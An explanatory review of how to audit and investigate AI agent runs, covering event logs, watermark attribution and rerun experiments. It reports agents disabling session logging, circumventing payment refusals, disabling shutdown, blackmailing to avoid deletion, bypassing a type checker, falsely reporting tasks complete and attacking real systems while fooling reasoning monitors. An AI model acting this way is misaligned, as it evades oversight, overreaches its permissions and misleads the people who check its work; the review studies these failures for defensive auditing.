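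The verdicts in the table depend on several assumptions:

- The total starts at zero, and payments only ever increase it.
- The auditor knows the price of the order and the rules in force at the time.
- Every payment goes through the framework, and each record contains everything of its kind in the right order.
- The recorded amounts match what the payment service paid.
- The full log would include an approval if anyone had given one. Otherwise, its absence means nothing.
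- Nobody has changed the record since the run.

These assumptions can fail, sometimes because of what the agent does. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a run in which the agent stopped the process recording its session. The test still scored the task as solved. An auditor with only the surviving part of the log might conclude that the agent had finished early and done nothing further.

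A company that writes its own log can also leave entries out. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which summarises earlier work on claims about agents, a record written only by the audited party can't establish that nothing is missing. Protecting the log against later changes doesn't solve this, because the protection covers only entries that were written. For the refund run, the auditor should compare the log with the payment service's records. If those records show a third payment, the log is incomplete.

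Collecting several kinds of evidence outside the agent's control can reduce this risk. The HarnessAudit system in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) logs every tool call, resource access, message between components and state change. It also takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run. The log shows the steps the agent took, and the snapshots can reveal changes that have no matching action in the log. However, HarnessAudit works with mock services in a test environment, and a company may not be able to take snapshots of a real bank's or airline's systems.

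A developer who prefers saved state could object that the final state fails on policies B and C only because it lacks the right fields. If the developer added the largest unapproved payment, the last refused amount and the sum paid since that refusal, an auditor could check all three policies from a few numbers, and the framework could discard the history. The same approach works for many other rules that a program can check step by step.

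I think this objection is correct for rules that the company knew about before the run.

Saving extra numbers in the state is less useful for an investigation, where the questions often arise only after something has gone wrong. An auditor might want to know whether the agent told the customer that the refund was complete before it had sent the money. The full log contains the answer, but the extra numbers don't, because nobody designed them for that question. An auditor with only the state also can't check whether the numbers are correct. If the code that updates "largest unapproved payment" has a bug, the auditor needs the log to recompute the value.

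### Recovering authorship when the log is missing

Sometimes the auditor has no log. People paste an agent's text into an email or a report, and the records stay on another company's servers or disappear. If several agents contributed to the text, the auditor may not know which one wrote the harmful part.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to store this information in the text itself. Their method is a kind of watermark, a statistical pattern that a program can detect. It works as follows:

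1. Each agent has its own key. While the agent writes, the key slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time.
2. An auditor with a registry of all the keys moves a window of 64 tokens along the finished text and calculates how well each key fits.
3. Where the best-fitting key changes, the auditor's program marks a boundary. It then assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

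The main experiment used groups of four, five or six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. Each of the nine combinations of size and arrangement had 484 samples, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, generated all the text. The experiment measured the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent, and how closely the recovered order of agents matched the real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

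| Method | Tokens assigned correctly | Match with the real order |
|---|---|---|
| The new watermark | 82–87% | 0.91–0.95 |
| Two older watermarks | 74–84% | 0.33–0.62 |
| A statistical model that compares the text with a prototype of each agent | 73–77% | 0.78–0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, reading the text without a key | 19–32% | Not measured |

The new method was the best on both measures, but in assigning tokens it beat the statistical model, which needs no watermark, by only about 5 to 12 percentage points. Asking a language model to guess the authors was close to useless.

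A second experiment tested whether the recovered names help to explain a failure. It used Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. A model had to find both, using three procedures. With the agents' original names, it identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases. Without any names in the transcript, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%, as expected. With the names recovered from the watermark, accuracy rose to between 22% and 24%.

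This is a clear improvement, but the model still identified the wrong agent about three times out of four. It found the decisive step in only 4% to 15% of cases, compared with 3% to 10% without the watermark. Results this inaccurate might help an auditor decide where to look first, but they would be a poor basis for holding anyone responsible.

The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, so it can't help with older text or with agents whose operators don't cooperate. Ordinary editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by about 5 percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unwatermarked text. The experiments didn't test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

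Even perfect attribution would recover only the order of the agents' segments in the final text, not which agents communicated with each other or which tools they called. In the refund run, the surviving text might be the message to the customer. The watermark could show which agent wrote it, but the message contains no trace of the refused request or the split payment, so policies B and C would remain undecidable. Nian and colleagues accept this limit and say the experiments provide no evidence that the method can check policies.

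### What the scan of six projects measured

*Auditable Agents* also argues that most public agent software isn't ready for an audit. It bases this on a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 findings and classified 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues describe this as a lower bound, reasoning that software with basic security problems is unlikely to meet the stricter requirements of an audit.

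The scanner in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reads a program's code and settings without running the program. It looks for security faults such as unchecked input that reaches a dangerous command, passwords in the code, and tools with access to too many files. Whether a project has these faults does not show whether it logs every call with its arguments and result.

The two are somewhat connected, because an attacker who can run commands inside the agent's process may be able to change a log that the same process writes. But this applies only to some of the faults, and a log on a separate system might survive. Nian and colleagues say that the findings do not directly measure auditability, and they list as an open problem whether a scan of the code could predict which parts of an audit will lack evidence.

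The number 617 is also uncertain as a count of security faults. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. On a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, the scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms. It did much worse on two other projects, Langflow and Aider. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked those findings by hand and confirmed no vulnerabilities in Langflow and three in Aider. Many were false alarms, such as dummy keys in test files reported as real passwords.

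Lv and colleagues were comparing the scanner with their own competing tool, so they also had an interest in the result. But *Auditable Agents* contains a similar warning. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatically classified 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the proportion may not apply to the six projects. Still, a count that includes an unknown number of false alarms can't be a lower bound.

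The scanner, like the watermark, is one of Nian and colleagues' own tools, and they call for replication by others. *The Auditable AI Ecosystem*, an overview from the University of Southern California, presents the group's tools as parts of a single programme. The argument about missing fields is unaffected, because anyone can check it on paper. The claim about public agent software needs a different test, which is to run each project on known tasks and count how many of the agent's actions, including the blocked ones, appear in its records.

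## Rebuilding the state from an event log

In event sourcing, the framework appends each event to a log, never edits an entry, and computes the current state by applying an update rule to the events in order. A program that has all the events of a run can therefore compute the run's final state by applying the same rule. Developers of business software used this design long before anyone built agents with it.

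In principle, rebuilding the state from an event log removes the need to choose between a log and a saved state, because the log provides both. How far an auditor can rely on the rebuilt state depends on what the framework records in the log and on what happens outside it.

### One log, four operations

With event sourcing, the invented refund run would leave a log like this:

| No. | Event | Total refunded, in euros |
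|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the order | 0 |
| 2 | The agent requests a payment of 180 | 0 |
| 3 | The framework refuses it | 0 |
| 4 | The agent requests a payment of 90 | 0 |
| 5 | The payment service confirms it | 90 |
| 6 | The agent requests another payment of 90 | 90 |
| 7 | The payment service confirms it | 180 |
| 8 | The agent writes to the customer | 180 |
| 9 | The agent closes the case | 180 |

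The framework stores the events and computes the last column. The refusal is in the same record the agent uses to continue, so nobody has to maintain a separate refusal log.

A careful framework writes a payment to the log in four steps:

1. It creates an event for the request, with a number, a time and the arguments.
2. It appends the event to permanent storage.
3. It sends the request to the payment service.
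4. It appends the service's answer as a second event and updates the total.

To read the state, the framework starts from an empty state and applies the update rule to each event, which programmers call replaying or folding the log. Replaying a long log is slow, so a framework can save a checkpoint and replay only the events after it. If the checkpoint is lost, the framework can recompute it from the log.

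After a crash, a new process loads the log, computes the state and looks for unanswered requests. The hard part is then deciding what to do about each one.

To branch from an earlier point, the framework copies the events up to that point into a new log, and the agent continues from there. Suppose an operator branches after event 3 to see whether the agent would now ask for approval. An auditor can still find both payments in the original log, but the new log contains neither, so the agent might pay again, as it might after a rollback.

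### Frameworks that use an event log

OpenHands, one of the six projects that Nian and colleagues scanned, is an open-source agent for writing software. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that records messages, tool calls and results as events in an append-only log, with separate event types for errors and for actions that a user rejected. The log also records each compaction as an event that contains the summary and identifies the events that the summary replaces. The framework applies the compaction only when preparing the model's input, so the log keeps the full history.

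Wang and colleagues measured the time and storage this takes, using 39,870 events from 433 recorded coding conversations. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, and the median conversation took up 380 kilobytes. They write that recovery from a crash takes under 20 milliseconds even for the longest conversation, which had 358 events, but their table lists 32.1 milliseconds: 18.9 for replay and the rest for finding actions without a result. Either figure is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. However, they timed these operations only on recorded data. They didn't crash running agents or check whether any events were missing.

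The redesign also reduced failures caused by OpenHands itself from 78 to 30 per thousand conversations during a 15-day trial with real users. This is weak evidence for event sourcing, because Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing a network connection between two parts of the system.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework in which even goals and rules are events. Each event records the component that produced it and, where there is one, the earlier event that caused it, so a reader can trace a claim in a finished report back to the model request behind it. In the demonstration, ActiveGraph researched three companies for an investor, making 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and producing 671 events. A second run produced an identical log, which was to be expected because all the model and tool responses came from files prepared in advance.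 Nakajima doesn't claim a large-scale evaluation.

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes a design for software projects in which agents can't write files or log entries themselves. An agent submits a proposed change. A separate program checks its format and permissions, writes the files, appends the events to the log and recomputes a list of tasks. To verify the list, the program replays the log and compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result with the stored hash.

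Verification succeeded in both case studies. The first was a small website with 9 tasks and 49 events, for which dos Santos Filho simulated the controlling program with a combination of coding tools. In the second, four agents worked on a clinical dashboard for about 15 hours, producing 86 events and finishing 31 of 50 tasks.

The second log still has gaps. It has no entries for assigning tasks to agents or writing files, steps that dos Santos Filho argues a reader can infer from the entries in which agents claim and complete tasks. But those entries might look the same if a file write had failed. The log also contains only 30 completions, although 31 tasks were reported finished. The difference is unexplained, though a task already marked as done at the start might account for it. Both case studies report zero rejected outputs, but the second log has no event type for rejections, so its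 zero is weak evidence that no outputs were rejected.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Amazon that stores its records in Git. Only one component can append to an agent's log, and it stores each request before the action starts. After a crash, the next process closes whatever was still open and continues. To rewind an agent, L3M appends a marker that hides the later turns from the model but leaves them in the log, and it restores changed files from saved copies.

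L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. They proved, for example, that at most one model call is open at a time. These proofs are stronger evidence than a demonstration, but Eisenach and colleagues say that they proved properties only of individual checks and argued, without proof, that the checks combine into a safe whole.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes an append-only log for Anthropic's hosted agents as well. In an earlier version, the log, the framework and the agent's workspace shared one container, an isolated environment for running software, so Anthropic lost the session if the container failed. The log is now stored outside the framework, so if the framework crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The only measured benefit is a shorter wait for the first output, which fell by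 roughly 60% in the median case because the model no longer has to wait for a container to start. Anthropic gives no figures for how often recovery succeeds.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) claims that the log contains every model call, tool call and result, and that a reader can reconstruct a whole run from it. There is no test of this. The framework writes the log as append-only, but the log lasts only until the customer deletes the session.

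*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports the longest trial, in which one agent worked for one operator over 23 days. The agent has ten append-only stores and computes its current memory by replaying them. Another log, with 24,035 entries, covers model calls, tool calls and safety decisions. Brady writes that this makes every decision reconstructable, but presents the trial as an illustration rather than proof.

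Springdrift also shows that an agent can have access to less than its full log. At startup, it loads only the last 30 days by default, though the trial was too short to reach that limit. Regular housekeeping also merges similar cases and removes some old ones. An investigator should therefore read the stored files directly instead of relying on the agent's search tools.

### Replaying the model's answers

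A model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, so an event-sourced framework has to record each answer and reuse it when it replays a run.

ActiveGraph does this by computing a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, the model's name and the available tools. During replay, it looks for a recorded response to a request with the same hash. It matches tool calls by the tool's name and arguments. Nakajima doesn't explain how this works for two identical calls, such as the two payments of 90 euros, though the log would still contain both responses.

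ActiveGraph has two replay modes, and an auditor who wants to check an old run needs the strict one. Strict mode runs the components again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. Permissive mode, the default when someone loads a run, calls the model again if a developer has changed the prompt since the original run, and the new answers become events in a new run.

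Strict replay works only if the developers' code does the same thing every time. Nakajima therefore forbids the code from reading the clock, generating random numbers or contacting outside services except through the framework. ActiveGraph doesn't enforce these rules in advance. If a developer's code breaks them by contacting a payment service directly, the log won't include the payment, and a strict replay could make the payment again.

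A successful replay shows that the recorded responses and the current code produce the recorded events, but not that the payment service actually returned those responses. If event 5 wrongly contains a confirmation, every replay will produce the same wrong total.

In a later paper, Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, revises the earlier claims by separating seven things that people mean by "replay". Three of them matter most here:

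- computing the same state from the same events
- running the code again with recorded results and no new calls
- showing that the outside world matches the log

Being able to compute an agent's state from its log doesn't guarantee that the agent can safely continue from that state. Nakajima tested this on 5,540 public logs, at all 317,296 points where someone could cut a log and continue from there. The program could compute the state correctly at every cut. At 36,251 of them, or 11%, the agent could not safely continue because the cut fell between a model request and its answer. At another 38%, it could continue only if the framework reused a recorded answer instead of making the call again.

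Nakajima also examined 121 branches that users of the framework had made. The copied events matched the originals in every case, but no branch crossed an action that affected an outside system. The study is therefore good evidence that copying a log works, but not of how well branching works around actions such as payments or emails.

Reusing the answers doesn't guarantee the same log if the components run in a different order. In one of Nakajima's examples, two components react to the same event by writing to the same field. One writes 1 and the other writes 2, so the final value depends on which writes last. The log preserves the order, so an auditor can explain the result, but rerunning the agent may produce a different one.

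### Data outside the log

A framework can call the log its single source of truth and still keep other data elsewhere.

| Framework | Data outside the event log | What an auditor may be unable to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The agent's status, usage statistics and approval rules, in a file that the framework overwrites | Which approval rules applied when the agent acted |
| ESAA | The contents of the project's files | Whether the files still match the recorded work |
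| L3M | Short notes that the framework adds to each model request | The exact text that the model received |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | The container with the agent's files, which Anthropic saves separately | What a file contained at a particular step |

The approval rules in OpenHands are probably the most important of these, because a user can change them during a session. If a user raised the limit for unapproved payments from 50 to 100 euros, the file would contain only the new limit. OpenHands has an event type for such changes, so an auditor may find the old limit in the log, but should first check that a change produces an event.

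In ESAA, the hash covers the task list and not the files. Someone could rewrite a finished program, and the verification would still succeed.

Some gaps in the log are deliberate. OpenHands replaces passwords and access keys in tool outputs with a fixed label, and removes them when it saves data. Otherwise, anyone who could read the log could use them. But if an agent used the wrong customer's key, the log might not contain enough to show it.

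The update rule is also outside the log, so if a developer changes it, the same events can produce a different state. For example, if a new version of the refund software counts vouchers as refunds, replaying an old run with it might give a total that the agent never had. To find out what state the agent was in, an auditor needs both the events and the version of the software that was running at the time.

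### A crash between a payment and its result

Suppose the refund agent's process stops just after event 4. The framework has sent the first payment of 90 euros but hasn't recorded an answer. There are several possibilities:

| What happened to the payment | Log of completed actions only | Log of requests and results | Payment service's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No payment | Request without a result | No payment |
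| The service refused it | No payment | Request without a result | Refusal or no payment |
| The service paid, but its answer got lost | No payment | Request without a result | Payment of 90 |
| The request is still on its way | No payment | Request without a result | No payment yet |

Within each log, the entry is the same in every row, so a reader can't tell from either one what happened. The log of completed actions is also misleading, because it looks as if the agent never tried to pay. When the log has separate entries for the request and the result, a reader can at least see that a payment may have gone out and that somebody has to check. Replay can't settle the question, because it would produce the same unanswered request each time.

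This works only if the framework stores the request before sending it, as L3M does. Dos Santos Filho states the same principle for ESAA, but in the listed implementation steps, the program writes files before it appends the events. A crash in between would leave a changed file with no log entry to explain it.

Even L3M can't close the gap completely. The framework and the payment service write to separate storage, so a crash can happen after one write but before the other. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge this and say that L3M recovers only the conversation. When OpenHands recovers, it looks for actions without results, which detects the problem but doesn't resolve it. Anthropic doesn't explain what a new copy of its framework does if the last event is an unanswered request.

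An agent can ask the payment service whether a payment went through before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents do this in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. When the service had completed the action but its reply was lost, the most capable models almost always checked first, and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked before the request arrived, found nothing and tried again.

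More careful checking can't solve this. Li proves it by comparing two situations. In one, the first request is lost, so the agent must eventually send it again to finish the task. In the other, the first request is delayed until after the moment when the agent would resend it. Every check before that moment gives the same result in both situations, so the agent resends in both, and in the case of the delayed request the customer gets paid twice. Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known.

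The better solution is an idempotency key, a unique code that the framework attaches to the request. If the service receives two requests with the same key, it executes only one of them. When every service in Li's tests accepted such keys, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key out of the first request or changed it before trying again. An event log helps because the framework can store the key there with the request, and a new process can find it after a crash.

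The recovering program has to decide within minutes whether to pay again, but an auditor usually arrives days later, when any delayed request has either arrived or failed. The payment service's records can then show whether the payment was made, provided that the auditor can match them to the log. Matching by amount isn't enough. If the log contains two requests for 90 euros and the service lists one payment, the auditor can't tell which request it belongs to unless the log entry and the payment record contain the same key.

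An agent's own account of a run is a poor substitute for the event log. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action.

When the payment service's answer arrives, the framework or an operator should append it as a new event, with its source and date, and leave the original request unchanged. If the service did pay, the total then rises to 90. The log still shows that nobody on the shop's side knew this at the time of the crash, which matters if the auditor must judge whether it was reasonable for the agent to pay again.

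## Finding out why an agent went wrong

An action log can show that an agent split a payment, but not what the agent had read beforehand. For an investigator, this is probably the best reason to want saved state. Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* argues that if a log contains only the model's output, an investigator has to infer the information behind it, whereas replaying an event log up to the decision gives the exact state. Akka sells software that does this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its criticism of output-only logs is fair.

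The argument depends on three assumptions: that the saved state contains what the model read, that an investigation has to explain why the agent acted as well as establish what it did, and that what the model read and wrote contains the explanation. Each assumption holds only in some cases.

### What the model had read

Suppose the refund agent had retrieved a help page that said, "If the system refuses a large refund, pay it in smaller amounts." An employee had written this years earlier because of a fault in an old card terminal, and corrected it the morning after the refund. A log of every call, including the refused one, would look the same whether the agent followed the page or thought of splitting the payment on its own. The shop should fix its help pages if the agent followed the page, but restrict the agent if it came up with the idea.

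An investigator who wants to tell these cases apart might look for five things:

| What the investigator wants | What it could show in the refund run | Whether it usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context for the response | Whether the model had the approval rule and the help page in front of it | Sometimes. A detailed trace may contain it, but checkpoints often lack the exact prompt |
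| The version of any retrieved documents and memory | What the help page said that day | Only if someone saved the text or the source keeps old versions |
| The model and its settings | Whether the shop had recently switched to a model that behaves differently | The name often does, the exact version and settings less often |
| The reasoning text | How the model justified the split | Often only as a summary or an encrypted block |
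| The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing | Possibly whether the model treated the split as a way around the rule | Almost never, though a company that has the model can recompute them from the exact context |

A context snapshot is a copy of the complete input for one response, including instructions, messages, tool descriptions and retrieved text. Akka promises an exact reconstruction of the state, which can differ from this input. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations, many frameworks give the model only the most recent part of a long conversation, which may leave out important early instructions. The refund agent's state could therefore still contain the approval rule after the model had stopped receiving it. An investigator who read only the state would conclude that the agent had ignored the rule.

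Even a snapshot shows only what was available to the model. Wang and colleagues note that models can underuse information in the middle of a long context, so the approval rule might have been in the input but had little influence on the response.

Saving every snapshot in full takes a lot of space, because each one repeats most of the previous one. If each of n steps adds k tokens to the conversation, the snapshots total k × n(n+1)/2 tokens. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is about 5 million tokens, or 50 times the length of the final conversation. A framework can avoid this by storing each message once and recording which messages it sent for each response. If it shortens or edits a message, it has to keep both versions. A hash of the full request, like the one ActiveGraph computes, lets an investigator check whether a reconstructed context is right, but a missing context can't be recovered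 from the hash.

The log also needs to include the text of each document as the agent retrieved it. If it contains only the address of a help page that has since been corrected, an investigator who opens the page will find the corrected text and may blame the agent for disobeying instructions it never received.

### When the reason matters

An auditor can often reach a verdict without knowing why the agent acted. All three policies for the refund run concern what the agent did, and *Auditable Agents* divides a verdict into five parts, none of which is a motive. If the shop only needs to know whether a payment had approval, a context snapshot adds nothing to a log that contains the payment and the approval.

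The reason an agent went wrong matters more when a company has to decide what to do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post that summarises research on investigating models' motives, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need more expensive protection. The post calls the first case a mistake, because the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and the second misalignment, because the model knew it was violating the user's intent.

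The action alone rarely shows which of these happened. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a less alarming explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism because they were unclear about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. This looked like self-preservation, but it disappeared when researchers clarified the priority. In another, researchers inserted fake defamatory articles about Anthropic, and Claude Opus 4.5 interpreted them as an attempt to manipulate it and made up search results.

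These cases show that an investigator who infers an agent's motive from an action log can easily get it wrong. They were chosen to make the post's point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is harmless.

### Whether the reasoning text gives the reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not establish why they acted. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Relying on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic later had to correct itself. A later assessment concluded that it should not have made such strong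 claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. To test this, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, without the rest of the conversation, to a separate copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly judged only three outputs, or about 1%, that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

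This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question about each output, while the original model was working on a task. It had also read that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. But these factors alone are unlikely to explain a difference between 79% and 1%, especially as the run went on and the signs of a real network accumulated.

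Anthropic also interrupted saved copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged a possible effect in up to about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero after the framework first compacted the context, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. An investigator who asked the model for its reasons would therefore get different answers depending on which part of the run was in the model's context.

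The model's answers also changed with the wording of the question. When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. When they asked the model why it was continuing despite possible harm, it withdrew its earlier admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. These answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of the same belief.

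Unlike most investigators, Anthropic can also examine the model's activations. One of its tools turns them into short descriptions in ordinary language. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own. Activations might eventually provide a check on models' self-reports, but for now they are harder to interpret than the text.

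Reasoning text can also mislead software meant to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Reasoning text can still help explain why an agent went wrong. In a different incident, the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and included the assumption that the exercise covered it. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which is consistent with its stated reasoning. Investigators also need the text to think of explanations to test, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* points out. For the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with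 the raw reasoning, according to Redwood Research, one of the organisations involved.

A framework could require the model to state a reason with every tool call, so that even a plain action log would include the reasons. These would help readers follow a run, but they would be no more reliable than the rest of the model's text.

### Rerunning the model from a saved context

A better way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. With a saved context, an investigator can do this as follows:

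1. Load the context from just before the action.
2. Run the model from there many times and count how often it takes the action.
3. Change one thing, such as removing the help page.
4. Run the model equally often with the changed context and compare the two rates.

The effect of the change is the difference between the two probabilities:

effect = P(action | changed context) − P(action | original context)

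A rerun needs new answers from the model, whereas the strict replay of an event log reuses the recorded ones. If the refund agent splits the payment in 60 of 100 reruns with the help page and in 2 of 100 without it, the page was very probably an important cause. If the two rates are about the same, the shop should look for another cause.

This method has overturned some natural interpretations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes work by Hopman and colleagues on tests in which models blackmail people who threaten to delete them. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, and removing that instruction reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. In a related experiment, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning had a negligible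 effect on the blackmail rate, though a reader of the transcript would probably have taken them as the motive.

Anthropic used reruns to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5:

| Change to the context | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|
| Technical hints that the network was real, added just before the model committed to its plan | About 45% acted outside the test environment, much the same as without the hints |
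| One line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | None uploaded the package by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| A reminder of the permitted targets immediately before the next step | 90% stopped |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |

With the hints, the model wrote in 88% of the reruns that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still acted as often. This counts against the claim that Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought the target was simulated. However, the outright statement stopped the upload by the original route, so the model's view of its surroundings had some influence. The results fit a model that avoided harming real systems only when it was close to certain that they were real.

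Reruns can also show that the original run was unusual. One of Anthropic's internal research models attacked outside systems, recognised the name of a real company, declared the company off limits and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original outcome was at least partly luck. The transcript alone makes it look as if a safeguard worked, though late.

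Rare outcomes like this one can take many reruns to detect. If an outcome has probability p and the reruns are independent, the probability of never seeing it in n reruns is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5.5% and n = 20, this is 32%, so an investigator who ran the model 20 times would have about a one in three chance of wrongly concluding that it never stops. It takes 53 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Reruns don't remove this limit, because they estimate how the model tends to behave in a situation and can't show what produced one particular response.

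An investigator can also test an explanation by checking its predictions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a type checker, a tool that finds certain programming errors, to existing code. The code already contained many of these errors, which blocked the model from saving its work. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there was less to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It didn't choose a narrower review more often after cheating, so they found no good evidence that it was hiding anything. They accept that the model may have recognised the test.

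*Propensity Inference*, a study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies a similar approach to 23 models. The researchers vary 12 features of the environment, half of them strategic, and estimate how much each affects unsanctioned behaviour. They also guard against circular analysis, in which researchers test an explanation on the same data that suggested it. This is a risk after an incident, when an investigator has a single transcript and can try one edit after another until something changes the result.

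To rerun an agent, an investigator should have both the message history and a snapshot of the files, but even these may not be enough if the agent used live services. An investigator can't restore a payment service to its condition before a refund, for example, and shouldn't send it real payments in an experiment. In its reruns, Anthropic had another model invent the tool results, and warns that this may have made the behaviour less representative. The edited contexts also still contained the agent's earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged it to continue.

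The original model also has to remain available. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. An investigator who had only a newer model would have underestimated how likely the original behaviour was. A company that uses a model through a provider can lose the ability to run this test when the provider withdraws the model, even if the company has saved every context.

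METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, discussed investigators' access in July 2026 in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. One of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased prototype, so outsiders could run it only with OpenAI's help.

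METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. An agent framework's records can't establish this, because the training took place before the framework called the model. Even the developer may not find out. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found examples of such reasoning, but no single root cause.

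### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer debugging an agent often just wants to find the step that caused a run to fail, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task for a transcript of n steps, H = (h₁, h₂, ..., hₙ). A program has to predict the mistake step, e, which is the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the program predicts e exactly. Agent accuracy is the share in which the agent at the predicted step is the responsible one, even if the program picked the wrong step.

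A complete record does not seem to be enough for debugging, even for a capable model. The Who&When collection, which Nian, Cao and colleagues used to test their watermark, contains 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the tasks involve web browsing, writing code and extracting information from files. In the original 2025 tests, a model looked for the error by reading the whole transcript at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly halving the section that contained the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the model's accuracy at identifying the faulty step "miserable".

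Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, so it has to work out which earlier results each step relied on. It reports these results for two groups of runs, named after how people built the agent systems:

| Method | Step accuracy, algorithm-generated | Step accuracy, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, the best model without a special method | 38.8% | 18.9% |
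| FALAT, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |

FALAT also beat AgenTracer, a small model trained for this task on about 2,500 labelled failures, by 8.7 and 5.2 percentage points. These are useful improvements, and since a run may have dozens of steps, finding the right one even 29% of the time is far better than guessing. But a developer who trusted FALAT's answer would still look at the wrong step in more than half of the algorithm-generated runs and about seven in ten of the hand-crafted ones. FALAT named the responsible agent correctly in 68% of the algorithm-generated runs and 73% of the hand-crafted ones, where it was worse at finding the step. A company therefore shouldn't take success at one task as evidence of success at the other.

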